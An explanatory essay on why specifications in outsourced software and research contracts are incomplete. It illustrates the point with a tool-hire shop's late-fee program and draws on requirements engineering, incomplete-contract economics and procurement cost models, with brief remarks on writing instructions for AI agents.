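# Incomplete specifications in outsourced software and research, and what they teach about delegating work to AI

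## What a specification is and who relies on it

Outsourcing means paying an outside party to do work that a person or organisation might otherwise do in-house. Companies buy much of their software this way, and governments and firms also buy research this way. The client is the person or organisation that wants the work done, and the contractor is the firm, freelancer or university laboratory that does it. Since the contractor does not work in the client's business and may never visit it, the client writes or approves a specification, which describes what the contractor must deliver. Whether the specification is one paragraph or several hundred pages long, it leaves out things that the client needs.

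Much software is outsourced offshore, to contractors in other countries, usually ones where wages are lower. The client and contractor may not share an office or a first language. In contract research, the client pays for an investigation whose result nobody yet knows, so the instructions are even harder to write. *35.002 General*, a passage in the US federal government's purchasing rules, distinguishes research from ordinary supplies and services because most research contracts have objectives for which the work or methods "cannot be precisely described in advance".

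People now write similar instructions for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Someone who asks an agent to build a booking system is in some ways like a client, so some of what clients and contractors have learned may apply to them.

### Requirements and specifications

A requirement is something the client needs to be true in the world once the work is finished. It is easy to confuse with a specification, and the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) explained the difference in *The meaning of requirements* with the example of a lift. The owner of a building wants the lift to come to a floor when someone there presses the button. This requirement concerns people, buttons and floors, but the program that controls the lift has no direct contact with most of these. It can switch a motor on and off and read sensors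 in the shaft.

Whether the program meets the requirement depends on facts about the lift. In Jackson's example, the sensor at each floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. In a building where the car coasts for 12 inches, the same program would leave it nearly four inches above the floor, even though the program contains no error and still does what its specification describes.

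Jackson writes the relationship as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the facts about the surroundings, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by logic from E and S together. If someone gets E wrong, or leaves part of it out, a contractor can satisfy S completely and R will still fail. Jackson separates failures of this sort from ordinary programming mistakes, and notes that they can be disastrous. Pamela Zave, who worked out the framework with Jackson, puts the point about surroundings more strongly: for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

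Jackson uses "specification" only for a description complete enough that a programmer could build from it without knowing anything else about the surroundings. In commercial use, the word covers any written description of what the contractor must deliver, and many of these fall well short of Jackson's standard. A specification in this looser sense is incomplete if a contractor could satisfy it to the letter and still not meet the client's requirements.

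### One commission from request to final payment

Suppose the owner of a shop that rents out tools by the day wants to replace a paper ledger with software. The owner posts a request on a website for freelancers for a program to handle bookings, returns and payments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-Clar* that requests for freelance software work typically leave out critical requirements. A programmer replies with some questions. Each question and the owner's answer together make a clarification, which fills a gap in the description of the work. After a few of these exchanges, the two agree on a two-page specification. One line reads "charge customers a fee for late returns", and the owner has said that the fee is £10 a day.

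The client and contractor then agree on how to price the work. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the contractor. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for hours and expenses, so the bill grows with the work. The choice depends a good deal on how clear the specification is. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of the US federal purchasing rules, a firm fixed price suits work with clearly defined specifications. Officials may use time and materials only when nobody can accurately estimate the extent or duration of the work at the outset. They must then set a ceiling price, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk. They must also monitor the contractor's performance more closely, because a contractor on hourly rates earns no extra profit by being efficient.

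Federal agencies use fixed-price contracts by default, and an executive order of April 30, 2026 strengthened that preference. At most agencies, the head must now approve a written justification for any other type of contract worth $10 million or more, though research and development contracts are exempt. The exemption makes sense because a contractor can name a firm price only for work that someone has described.

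The shop owner and the programmer agree on a fixed price of £3,000, in two instalments. On Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work, the client deposits the money for each stage before the work on it begins, and a third party holds it. When the freelancer submits the work, the client has 14 days to approve it or ask for changes. If the client does nothing in that time, the freelancer gets the money anyway. (For hourly work the cycle is shorter: Upwork bills the logged hours each Monday, and the client has until Friday to dispute them.)

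The programmer builds the system and submits it. The owner then runs an acceptance test, a check that decides whether delivered work counts as done. The owner enters a drill hire due back on Tuesday, marks the drill as returned on Thursday, and sees the correct fee of £20, so the late-fee line passes.

On the second Monday of trial use, a customer returns a sander that was due on Saturday. The program counts two days and calculates a late fee of £20. But the fee should be £10, because the shop is closed on Sundays and the owner has never charged anyone for a Sunday in fifteen years.

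The program does charge customers a fee for late returns. In Jackson's terms, the missing piece is a fact about the surroundings, that the shop is closed one day a week. The same line and code would have worked for a shop that opened every day.

The owner asks the programmer to correct the fee. Correcting or redoing delivered work that does not meet the requirement is called rework, and they must now decide who pays for it. If the specification had excluded Sundays, the programmer would have had to make the correction within the £3,000. It didn't, so the programmer can fairly reply that the work matches the document. They agree on a change order, which is a formal alteration of the agreed work, usually with a new price. The programmer adds a calendar of closed days for £150. The owner tests it with a hire that runs over a weekend, then makes the final payment.

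Large clients often have more power at this stage than a shopkeeper does. Most US government contracts let the contracting officer issue a change order without the contractor's consent, as long as the change is within the contract's general scope. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the contractor must normally continue the work as changed while the two sides negotiate a fair price adjustment. Officials should settle that price beforehand if they can do so without harming the government's interest. A private client has only the powers its contract grants.

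Timing mattered in the shop's case as well. If no customer had been late over a weekend during the two weeks of review, the owner would have found the mistake only after paying in full. A more official form of acceptance would not have helped either. Under *46.501 General*, when the US government accepts goods or services, it acknowledges that they conform with the contract's quality and quantity requirements. *Subpart 46.1* adds conditional acceptance, for work that does not conform and that the contractor must correct by a set date. The late-fee program conforms to the contract but is still wrong, so it fits neither description well.

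### Why the contractor could not simply have known

Library software gives some support to the idea that any sensible programmer would have thought of Sundays. Libraries have long charged for lateness, and their programs reflect what they learned. Polaris' *Calculating Overdue Fines*, the manual for one such program, describes a setting that excludes chosen days of the week from fines. With Sundays excluded, a reader who returns a book seven days late pays for six days.

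The same manual shows how many decisions a line like the shop's involves. A library has to decide whether to allow a grace period, what to do about unexpected closures, and whether to cap the total. Suppose a library closes on Sundays and allows two days' grace, and a reader has a book due on Friday and returns it on Monday. By default, Polaris counts the Sunday as one of the two days of grace, so the reader owes a fine. A library that wants closed days to extend the grace period must change a separate setting.

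Clients also disagree on the principle. When Hall proposed such an option for Koha, another library program, in *Add ability to exclude holidays when calculating rentals fees by time period*, Martha Fuerst replied that her library wanted to treat fines and rental charges differently. She thought it was right to leave closed days out of a fine, but that a borrower who rents an item over a holiday should pay for those days because they still have the use of it.

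Both arguments apply to the sander. The customer could not return it on Sunday, and may well have spent Sunday sanding a floor. Sunday should be free if the owner thinks of the late fee as a penalty, but it should count if the owner thinks of the fee as extra hire. General good sense does not settle the question, because the answer depends on how this particular shop works, and the programmer could have learned that only by asking or being told. "Late" is ambiguous in the way Jackson describes for words such as "sale" and "payment", which mean different things to different speakers, and to the same speaker at different times.

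More people rely on a specification than the two who agreed on it. In a larger firm, a salesperson may use it to price the job, programmers in another country may build from it, and a tester who has never spoken to the client may check the result against it. If the parties fall out, a judge may read it too. The English case of *Anglo Group v Winther Browne* (2000) concerned a company that had bought an off-the-shelf computer system. *Watford Electronics Ltd*, a note by the law firm CMS, reports that not all of the buyer's requirements had been spelled out in advance. In a passage that appears in SCL's *Blessed are the suppliers…*, the judge remarked that the parties would have been prudent to write down exactly which special needs the buyer had communicated and how they had agreed to meet them. The judge also held that the buyer of a standard system has a duty to communicate any special needs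 clearly, even if the contract doesn't mention that duty. A court might expect a programmer who builds something to order to ask more questions.

### Failures of knowledge and failures of interest

The story so far assumes that the programmer was honest and did not know the shop was closed on Sundays. But the programmer might have seen the opening hours on the shop's website, guessed that the owner would not want to charge for Sundays, and kept quiet because the price was fixed and a calendar of closed days would take an extra afternoon. Or the programmer might have kept quiet expecting to charge for a change order later. Economists call this opportunism, which means using a gap in an agreement for one's own gain at the other party's expense. The delivered code and the £20 fee on Monday morning would be the same in every version.

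The honest programmer made a mistake for lack of information, and asking the client a question and getting an answer would have prevented it. The silent programmer acted out of self-interest, so more information would not have helped unless it also changed what the programmer stood to gain. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies, and because an AI agent may know as little about the client's business as a contractor does without having a contractor's reasons to exploit it.

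### Instructions for an AI agent

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the instructions people give AI systems to contracts that fail to cover every case. One of their examples is an order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday, for $200. It looks complete but leaves out a condition both parties take for granted, that the buyer won't pay for rotten peas. They argue that conflicts of interest can arise with AI systems as well as with human contractors. Human contractors have aims of their own, so a client must give them a reason to put the client's interests first. An AI system in principle shares its designer's goal, since the designer sets it, but the goal as stated may differ from what the designer wanted. A system that pursues the stated goal can then work against the person it was meant to serve.

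The resemblance is clearer when it comes to knowledge. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, advises users to think of the model as a "brilliant but new employee who lacks context on your norms and workflows". It recommends showing the instructions to a colleague who knows little about the task, to see whether they could follow them. The tool-hire instruction, "charge customers a fee for late returns", might well pass that check, because a colleague would find nothing confusing in it and would charge for Sunday. Finding out how agents actually behave when their instructions have gaps takes experiments.

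Many people split a job into short tasks and write instructions for each, or let one agent divide the work among others. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a research system in which a lead agent splits up a question and passes the parts to subagents. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries, which together amount to a small specification. In Anthropic's tools for building such systems, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation, and the lead agent passes it only a written prompt.

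Suppose the shop owner gives the job to AI agents in four pieces: a booking calendar, a stock list, the late fees and the receipts. The owner includes the opening hours in the first set of instructions because a booking calendar needs them. The agent that works on late fees starts without those instructions. Unless the owner repeats the opening hours or the agent finds them in the finished calendar, it has no more information about Sundays than the freelancer had. But the late fees alone are a small enough task for the owner to think through carefully, and a wrong fee is easier to spot there than in a finished system. Dividing the work gives the owner more chances to leave something out and more chances to notice the omission, and it is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

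## Five ways a specification can be incomplete

The tool-hire specification omitted Sundays because the owner never thought to mention them. Specifications have gaps for other reasons too, and the reason affects whether a question from the programmer would have helped. The line about late fees, with one addition, illustrates five kinds of gap.

A specification can omit events that nobody foresaw. Suppose a river floods and closes the road to the shop on a Wednesday and Thursday. A customer whose drill was due on Wednesday returns it on Friday, and the program charges £20, which the owner thinks is absurd. Neither the owner nor the programmer had thought about floods, so the programmer would not have known to ask.

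Other cases are easy to foresee but too much work to write out. The owner knows that a late cement mixer does more harm in June than a late wallpaper stripper in January, and would treat a builder with an account differently from a stranger. Eighty tools, five types of customer and ten lengths of delay make 4,000 combinations. The owner could name a fair fee for any of them, but nobody writes out 4,000 fees for a £3,000 program, so the specification gives a single rate.

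The closed days are a different kind of gap. The owner knew about them but left them out because they seemed obvious. If the programmer had asked whether Sundays count, the owner would have answered immediately.

Sometimes the owner has no answer to give. For example, a sander that costs £45 new has run up a fee of £50 by its fifth day late, and the owner has not decided whether the fee should stop at the price of the tool. Asking might prompt a decision, but the owner might equally say "let me think about it". Meanwhile the programmer has to build something, and setting no limit would also make the decision for the owner.

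Finally, suppose the owner adds "be fair to regular customers" to the specification. This time the owner has put the wish into words, and the programmer may understand it. Both might agree that it is unfair to charge £10 to a builder who has hired tools every week for ten years and was late because of a puncture. But if they ended up in a dispute, neither could prove to a court that the program was fair or unfair, so the programmer could deliver almost anything and claim to have complied. The owner could replace the line with something provable, such as one free late day a year for anyone with ten hires in the past twelve months, but the builder would still have to pay if a second puncture made him late that year.

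### Ambiguity, error and deliberate latitude

A contractor can also follow an ambiguous or mistaken specification exactly and still not meet the client's requirements. Ambiguity and mistakes need different fixes from the five gaps, so it helps to treat them separately.

An ambiguous line covers the case but can be read in more than one way. If a drill is due at noon on Tuesday and comes back at nine on Wednesday morning, "£10 a day" could mean £10, because the date has changed, or nothing, because a full day has not passed. The owner only has to choose a reading. Neither reading helps the customer stranded by the flood or settles whether the fee has a limit. "Fair" is a different problem, because the owner and the programmer could agree exactly what they meant by it and still be unable to prove a breach.

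The Sunday fee is closer to the border, because "late" is also ambiguous. Days late can be counted by the calendar or by the shop's opening days, but the two counts give different fees only because the shop closes one day a week.

In a plain error, the specification covers the case but gives the wrong answer, as when the owner types £100 instead of £10. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of University of Waterloo course slides, separates faults in a similar way. Some requirements call for the wrong behaviour because someone misunderstood or misdescribed the situation, while other faults occur because the requirements don't mention the situation at all. The slides attribute 50 to 60 per cent of all software defects to the requirements phase and 10 to 20 per cent to implementation. An undecided question isn't yet an error of either sort. If the owner hasn't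 decided whether to limit a fee, a specification with no limit is neither right nor wrong until they do.

Deliberate latitude means the client leaves a choice open and would accept any result the wording allows. The owner doesn't care which programming language the programmer uses, so leaving the language out of the specification does no harm. The owner also knowingly left out the 4,000 missing fees, but that isn't deliberate latitude, because the owner cares what the program charges.

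Parties may also deliberately leave out things they care about. Organizations and Markets' *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013) summarises an argument by the economists Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Oliver Hart that explicit clauses can make it harder to renegotiate later. For example, if the specification had set a price of £150 for one possible addition, the owner might have treated £150 as the proper price for every other addition, including much harder ones. A client who leaves a clause out for this reason accepts the risk of a gap to make later negotiation easier.

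### How a missing assumption breaks the argument

Jackson's lift showed that a program can do everything its specification describes and still fail because of a fact about the building. Zave recounts how the two of them developed this idea from a joint paper of 1992 into "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", published in 1997. The usual way to write the condition from that work is

S, K ⊢ R

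where K, for domain knowledge, takes the place of Jackson's E, and S and K must together entail R. K contains statements about how the surroundings are, and R contains statements about how the client wants them to be. A sentence such as "customers return tools during opening hours" could belong to either, and a programmer who takes a wish for a fact will build the wrong thing.

As an example of the entailment, suppose the owner considers the late fee a penalty and the programmer has already added the calendar of closed days.

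- R: a customer pays £10 for each day, from the due date on, when they could have returned the tool and did not.
- S: the program charges £10 for each day from the due date to the day before the recorded return, leaving out days that its calendar marks as closed.

To get from S to R, K has to contain three facts:

- Staff record each return on the day it happens.
- The calendar marks exactly the days when the shop is closed.
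- A customer can reach the shop on any day it is open.

The program stops counting at the right point because staff record returns on the right day. It counts only days when the shop was open because the calendar is accurate. Customers can reach the shop whenever it is open, so the customer could have returned the tool on any of those days. The program therefore charges for exactly the days in R.

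The flood makes the last fact false. The shop was open on Wednesday and Thursday, the staff recorded Friday's return correctly, and the program charged £20 as specified. But the customer could not have reached the shop on either day, so under R the fee should be nothing. Without that assumption, R no longer follows.

The owner can fix this in more than one way. The programmer could change S so that staff can cancel a fee. The owner could change R and decide that customers bear the risk of bad roads. Or the shop could send a van for tools that customers cannot bring back, which would change the surroundings but not the code. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses using "satisfaction arguments" of this kind to show that a specification meets a requirement, as well as questioning the requirements and assumptions.

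Writing out the argument cannot supply a fact that nobody has thought of, but it forces the writer to state that customers can always reach the shop, and a colleague who reads that may well think of floods. It could have revealed the closed days in the same way. It helps less with the limit on the fee, because the owner has not yet settled R. The word "fair" causes trouble even earlier. Zave and Jackson's method relies on designations, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as informal descriptions of what the basic terms mean in the surroundings. Unlike "regular customer", "fair" is not easy to describe this way.

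### What both parties can see but a court cannot

The entailment is about whether the work would satisfy the client, whereas economists have asked what two parties with their own interests can put in a contract if a court has to enforce it. They call a fact observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if a party could also prove it to a court or other outsider. The unfairness of the builder's £10 fee is observable but not verifiable.

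*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the lecture for Hart's shared 2016 Nobel prize for work on contracts, explains the theory with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The owners of the plant and the mine sign a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't rule it out. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because the plant's owner would have to pay to bring coal from elsewhere. Economists call it hold-up when one party demands better terms once the other has invested and cannot easily leave. A plant owner who expects hold-up may build between several mines instead, and pay more for transport every year.

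Hart developed the theory with Sanford Grossman in 1986 and John Moore in 1990. It rests on these premises:

- When they sign, the parties cannot describe exactly what they will need, because it depends on too many possible events.
- Once events have unfolded, both can see what they need and describe it easily.
- They cannot write a contract that rewards every useful investment, such as a boiler suited to this mine's coal, because a court could not check it.
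- They bargain again after they have already spent the money.

If these all hold, each party will invest too little for fear of losing the gains, and it matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

### Maskin and Tirole's reply

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties who cannot describe future events may still be able to write a contract. If they can estimate their future gains and losses, they can base the contract on those and fill in the physical details later. The power plant in Hart's story can make such an estimate. It expects to be held up, and avoids the mine because it can estimate how much profit it would lose. Tirole (1999) identifies a tension in the theory of incomplete contracts, which assumes both that parties are rational and that they cannot overcome the costs of contracting.

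A simple version of their idea resembles an acceptance test. A buyer will need one particular good, worth a known amount v, but nobody can describe it yet. Under the contract, the seller will later describe a good, and the buyer will either accept it and pay v or reject it and pay nothing. The seller earns money only by offering the right good. Because the buyer pays the good's full value, the buyer gains nothing from the sale itself, but the two can share the benefit through a payment when they sign.

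That works when both know in advance how much the right good is worth. Otherwise, the contract must give the parties a reason to report its value truthfully. Maskin and Tirole build on a procedure by John Moore and Rafael Repullo, and Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, give an example with numbers. A good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. Both parties know which, but no court can tell. The contract sets out these steps:

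1. The buyer announces a value. If it is 14, the buyer pays 14 and the matter ends.
2. If the buyer announces 10, the seller can accept 10 or challenge.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to an outsider and can then buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer takes this offer, the seller receives the 6 and the fine of 9.
5. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 9 to the outsider, and each party has a half chance of getting the good.

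Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer announces 10. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays the fine of 9 whether or not they then buy the good. Buying at 6 gives the buyer a gain of 8, while a half chance of getting the good is worth 7, so the buyer buys. The seller gets 15, the fine plus the price, instead of 10, and so has a reason to challenge. Lying leaves the buyer with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while telling the truth would have left the buyer with 0.

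If the good really is worth 10, an honest buyer who was challenged would refuse the offer, because a half chance is worth 5 and buying at 6 would gain only 4. The seller would end up with 5 − 9 = −4 and so does not challenge. The buyer does best by telling the truth in both cases, and a court only has to check who announced what and who paid.

Maskin and Tirole prove a general result of this kind, often called the irrelevance theorem. If the parties can attach probabilities to their possible gains and losses, and can commit themselves not to renegotiate, they can do as well as if they could describe every event in advance. The theorem also requires that the best contract treat alike any situations that differ only in details nobody cares about. This condition fails in one of their examples, where a worker who makes an effort produces a blue widget and one who shirks produces a red one. The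 buyer doesn't care about the colour, but paying only for blue widgets would be an excellent way to reward effort. The parties can do that only if they think of colour beforehand. However, the models that economists had used to explain incomplete contracts mostly meet the condition.

### Renegotiation and small doubts

The procedure depends on fines that neither party would want to pay when the time came. Suppose the buyer has lied about a good worth 14, the seller has challenged, and the buyer refuses the offer. An outsider is about to collect 18, so both parties would be better off if they cancelled the contract and kept the money. If they split it equally, the buyer gets 7, compared with −1 from accepting the offer, and so refuses it. The seller also gets 7, less than the 10 available without a challenge. A seller who expects this will not challenge, so the lie succeeds.

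Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, and Ilya Segal, in separate work, used renegotiation to defend the original theory. In their models, a great many events are possible, and even a clever procedure leaves the parties no better off than having no contract. According to Hart, this result requires that both parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use outsiders, and can always renegotiate.

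Maskin and Tirole dispute the last of these. Parties could register their contract publicly and carry out the procedure before an arbitrator. They could also agree that whoever produces evidence of a second, secret contract collects a large penalty from the other, which would deter both from signing one. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin accepts renegotiation for the sake of argument and drops the assumption that the parties are indifferent to risk. Instead of paying an outsider, a party whose challenge fails wins or loses a very large sum against the other party on something like a coin toss. Neither party gains from the bet on average, so the other party has no reason to make a sound challenge fail, but anyone who dislikes risk will be afraid to make an unsound one.

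Hart does not defend the rescue very hard, and admits to not feeling "very comfortable" with its assumptions. His main evidence against Maskin and Tirole is that nobody seems to use their procedures. If the theory described real parties, he argues, some would have tried them in the eighteen years since the paper appeared. He doesn't think judges are to blame, because good ones would eventually have learned to enforce such contracts. He concludes that the parties are not fully rational. Maskin and Tirole ended up closer to Hart than the dispute suggests. They never expected anyone to use their procedures as written, and they too call for a theory of limited rationality. By 2002 Maskin had conceded that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their gains and losses.

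Aghion and Fudenberg's group found another weakness in the procedure, which assumes that both parties are certain of the good's value. Suppose instead that each has a very reliable impression of it, and that the buyer's is more reliable. The buyer believes the good is worth 14 but announces 10. A seller who expects buyers to be honest concludes that this one saw evidence for 10, trusts that evidence over their own, and does not challenge the announcement. The buyer gets away with the lie, so sellers cannot rely on buyers to be honest. This happens however small the doubts about the value are. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, considers a narrower range of doubts in response, on the ground that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does. But in this example, the lie succeeds even though the buyer already knows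 more than the seller.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested the procedure in a laboratory in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. It failed to produce honest reports in a substantial number of cases, even when both parties knew the value exactly. Many buyers thought they would profit from lying, and a substantial share of the lies came from people who doubted that their trading partner would act rationally. Lies became more common and persisted longer when the researchers introduced a little uncertainty about the value. This is direct evidence for Hart's suspicion that the problem is with the people who would have to use the procedure.

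### Which gaps the dispute covers

Maskin lists three common explanations for incomplete contracts: a court cannot verify some facts, the parties cannot foresee or describe some events, and some clauses cost too much to write. The theorem deals only with the second. Maskin sets aside the cost of writing, because economists have no accepted way to measure it, and grants that unverifiable facts may still limit the parties.

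The flood is therefore the clearest case for the theorem, but only if the owner had allowed for some unknown event making the fees wrong and could estimate its cost. The dispute is also relevant to "be fair to regular customers", because the challenges and fines are meant to reveal facts that both parties know but neither can prove. It is not relevant to the 4,000 fees. Nor is it relevant to the limit on the fee, because an owner who has not decided what they want has no definite gain or loss to report.

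Maskin and Tirole's result does not cover the closed days either, for a different reason. They assume that both parties know all the relevant facts by the time they carry out the procedure, although they suspect the result holds more widely. A programmer who had noticed the opening hours and kept quiet might speak up to avoid a fine, but the honest programmer did not know the shop closed on Sundays and would have had nothing to report.

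## How much detail is worth writing down

If settling and writing down each late fee took £50 of the shop owner's time, all 4,000 would cost £200,000, for a program that costs £3,000. Maskin could set this cost aside, but a client has to decide when to stop adding detail, and rough numbers are often enough for that.

### When a rule is worth writing

Suppose writing one rule into the specification costs £50, and adding it to the finished program costs £1,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the shop will ever need the rule, leaving it out costs £100 on average, so the owner should write it down. If the chance is 2 per cent, leaving it out costs only £20, and the owner should wait. The two costs are equal at 5 per cent. If changing the program costs only £100, as it might with an AI agent, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and the owner should write down only the rules the shop will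 probably need.

In general, a rule is worth writing if

p > w / m

where p is the chance that the client will need the rule, w is the cost of writing it and m is the cost of making the change later.

This assumes that the client knows p, at least roughly, so it doesn't help with a flood that nobody has thought of. It also assumes that someone notices the gap in time, and that the gap does no harm beyond the cost of the change. If wrong fees drive away £4,000 of business before the owner finds out, the omission costs £5,000 in all, and the rule is worth writing if p is above 1 per cent.

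In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye built a theory of incomplete contracts on a similar idea, with a fixed cost for every event that a contract covers. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) recounts an objection from Hart and Bengt Holmström that a well-worded clause may be cheap to write, and that its cost need not grow with the number of events it covers. The shop's fees support their objection. "A tenth of the tool's price for each day late, and half that for customers with an account" takes one line and sets all 4,000 fees. Some of them will be wrong, but the owner can write that line for £50 and save the effort for the cement mixer in June.

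### The model of Bajari and Tadelis

The cost of a later change, taken as given so far, depends in practice on the contract. A programmer who charges by the hour adds the calendar of closed days and bills for the afternoon. A programmer on a fixed price has to agree a change order with the owner first, and the owner can't easily take the half-finished program elsewhere. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, therefore treat the detail of the specification and the type of contract as one decision. Their theory, developed with private building work in mind, compares fixed-price contracts with cost-plus contracts, under which the client reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee.

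Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give a shorter version of the model, which goes as follows.

1. The client decides how much of a complete design to write down. Call this fraction τ, which is also the chance that the specification covers whatever comes up. With probability 1 − τ, the work will need a change.
2. Writing costs d(τ, T), where T is the complexity of the project. More detail costs more, and each extra bit of detail costs more in a complex project than in a simple one.
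3. The client chooses a contract. Production costs are lower under a fixed price, c<sub>F</sub>, than under cost-plus, c<sub>C</sub>, because a contractor on a fixed price keeps what it saves and so tries harder to save. Some of the saving reaches the client.
4. If the specification covers everything, the client gets the full value of the project, v. If it doesn't, the client gets only v<sub>F</sub> under a fixed price or v<sub>C</sub> under cost-plus. v<sub>F</sub> is the smaller, because the two sides have to renegotiate and only the contractor knows what the change will really cost.

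The client's expected gain under a fixed price is

τv + (1 − τ)v<sub>F</sub> − c<sub>F</sub> − d(τ, T)

and the formula for cost-plus is the same with C in place of F. For any given amount of detail, a fixed price is therefore better when

c<sub>C</sub> − c<sub>F</sub> > (1 − τ)(v<sub>C</sub> − v<sub>F</sub>).

The left side is the saving in production, and the right side is the chance of a change multiplied by the extra loss from making it under a fixed price.

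Complexity enters the model through τ. More detail makes changes less likely. Changes cost a client more under a fixed price than under cost-plus, so a fixed-price client gains more from detail and pays for a fuller specification. When a project is simple, detail is cheap, changes are rare and a fixed price is the better choice. As complexity grows, detail becomes more expensive, which hurts the fixed-price client more because it buys more detail. Beyond some level of complexity, the client does better to switch to cost-plus. It also does better to write a less detailed specification, because gaps cost less to repair under cost-plus.

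This example uses invented numbers to show both effects. A full specification covers 95 per cent of what might come up, and a thin one covers 60 per cent. A change costs the client £1,200 under a fixed-price contract and £200 under cost-plus, but production costs £300 more under cost-plus. The full specification costs £50 more than the thin one for a simple project and £600 more for a complex one. The table gives the expected total of these costs.

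| Contract and specification | Simple project | Complex project |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, full | £110 | £660 |
| Fixed price, thin | £480 | £480 |
| Cost-plus, full | £360 | £910 |
| Cost-plus, thin | £380 | £380 |

The £110, for example, is £50 for writing the specification plus £60 for a 5 per cent chance of losing £1,200. A fixed price with a full specification is best for the simple project, and cost-plus with a thin specification is best for the complex one. A fixed price with a thin specification, which is roughly what the shop owner bought, is best for neither.

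Bajari and Tadelis (2000) went further in *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, an earlier version of the paper, and concluded that clients do better to make the most complex products in-house. Complexity may matter less when the client and contractor expect to work together again, as Shi and Susarla (2009) argue in *Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement*, a study of outsourced information technology.

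### Paying too much for completeness

Bajari and Tadelis assume that a client who pays for more detail gets it. But the owner who forgot about Sundays first needed to think of them, and thinking also takes time and money. Tirole's 2008 paper is about this cost. The parties in it are rational, and they know that something may be wrong with their contract but not what it is.

Tirole measures how incomplete a contract is by the chance that the parties will have to change the design later, which equals 1 − τ. Page count would be a poor substitute because a long specification may still describe the wrong thing.

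In Tirole's model, a client and a contractor start from a standard design that may be wrong for the client. Before they sign a contract, the client can put effort into looking for a fault. If the client finds one, the contract specifies the right design. If the client misses one, the contractor delivers the standard design, the client discovers the fault in use, and the two bargain over a correction.

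Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a fault that makes the product worth £1,000 less to the client, and that correcting it after delivery costs the contractor £100. The correction creates a net gain of £900. If the two have equal bargaining power, the client pays £550, which covers the contractor's £100 cost and gives it half the gain.

Finding the fault early saves the two parties only £100 between them. The other £450 is hold-up, which moves money from one to the other. Raising the chance of finding the fault by one percentage point is therefore worth 20p to them jointly (1 per cent of 20 per cent of £100). It is efficient for the client to keep looking until the next percentage point would cost more than that.

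The client, however, wants to avoid the whole £550. But a contractor that expects to profit from corrections will accept a lower price for the standard design. If the contractor expects the client to find half of all faults, that discount is about £56, which the client loses by asking for the right design. Finding the fault still leaves the client £494 better off, and one more percentage point is worth 99p to it. The client therefore has reason to keep paying lawyers and consultants long after further searching has stopped being worth their fees to the two parties together. In Tirole's terms, the contract is then too complete.

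Clients can also search too little. If the correction cost £950 instead of £100, there would be hardly any hold-up to avoid. The client would pay for the whole search, but the contractor would get part of the benefit of an early discovery through the better price for the right design.

Tirole also considers a contractor that finds the fault before signing. It gains from keeping quiet in exactly the cases where the client searches too hard. With a £100 correction, speaking up would cost the contractor the £450 it could gain from hold-up and win back only the £56 discount. Part of what clients spend on detail is therefore a defence against opportunism. Even a perfectly honest contractor, though, would have to spend the £100 on the correction.

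More complete contracts leave less room for opportunism but take more work to design. In *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, Crocker and Reynolds (1993) used the pricing procedures in US Air Force contracts for aircraft engines to test whether the parties had balanced the two. They concluded that the degree of completeness reflected a wish to keep the total cost of contracting down. In an earlier thesis on the same engines, Reynolds (1989) examined how the tightness of a contract depended on the time until performance, technological uncertainty and the firm's reputation. This work is evidence that experienced parties leave gaps on purpose, but it concerns the contracts they chose and doesn't measure what the gaps later cost.

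### What changes cost in construction

Building work offers better measurements because changes are common and documented. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis cite six earlier studies of construction projects. In each study, more than half of the projects changed in cost by at least 2 per cent. The usual causes were defective plans and specifications, changes in what the client wanted built, and ground conditions that differed from the site report.

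Their own data cover about 4,100 private, non-residential projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Clients negotiated directly with a chosen contractor in 44 per cent of them, held an open competition in 18 per cent, and invited a few firms to bid in most of the rest. Clients were more likely to negotiate contracts for larger projects and those that involved more kinds of work. This fits the model if negotiated contracts are mostly cost-plus and auctioned ones mostly fixed-price, as people in the industry report, but the data do not include the type of contract or how the projects turned out. Bajari and colleagues also accept another explanation, that clients with complex projects want to talk to the contractor before the design is final.

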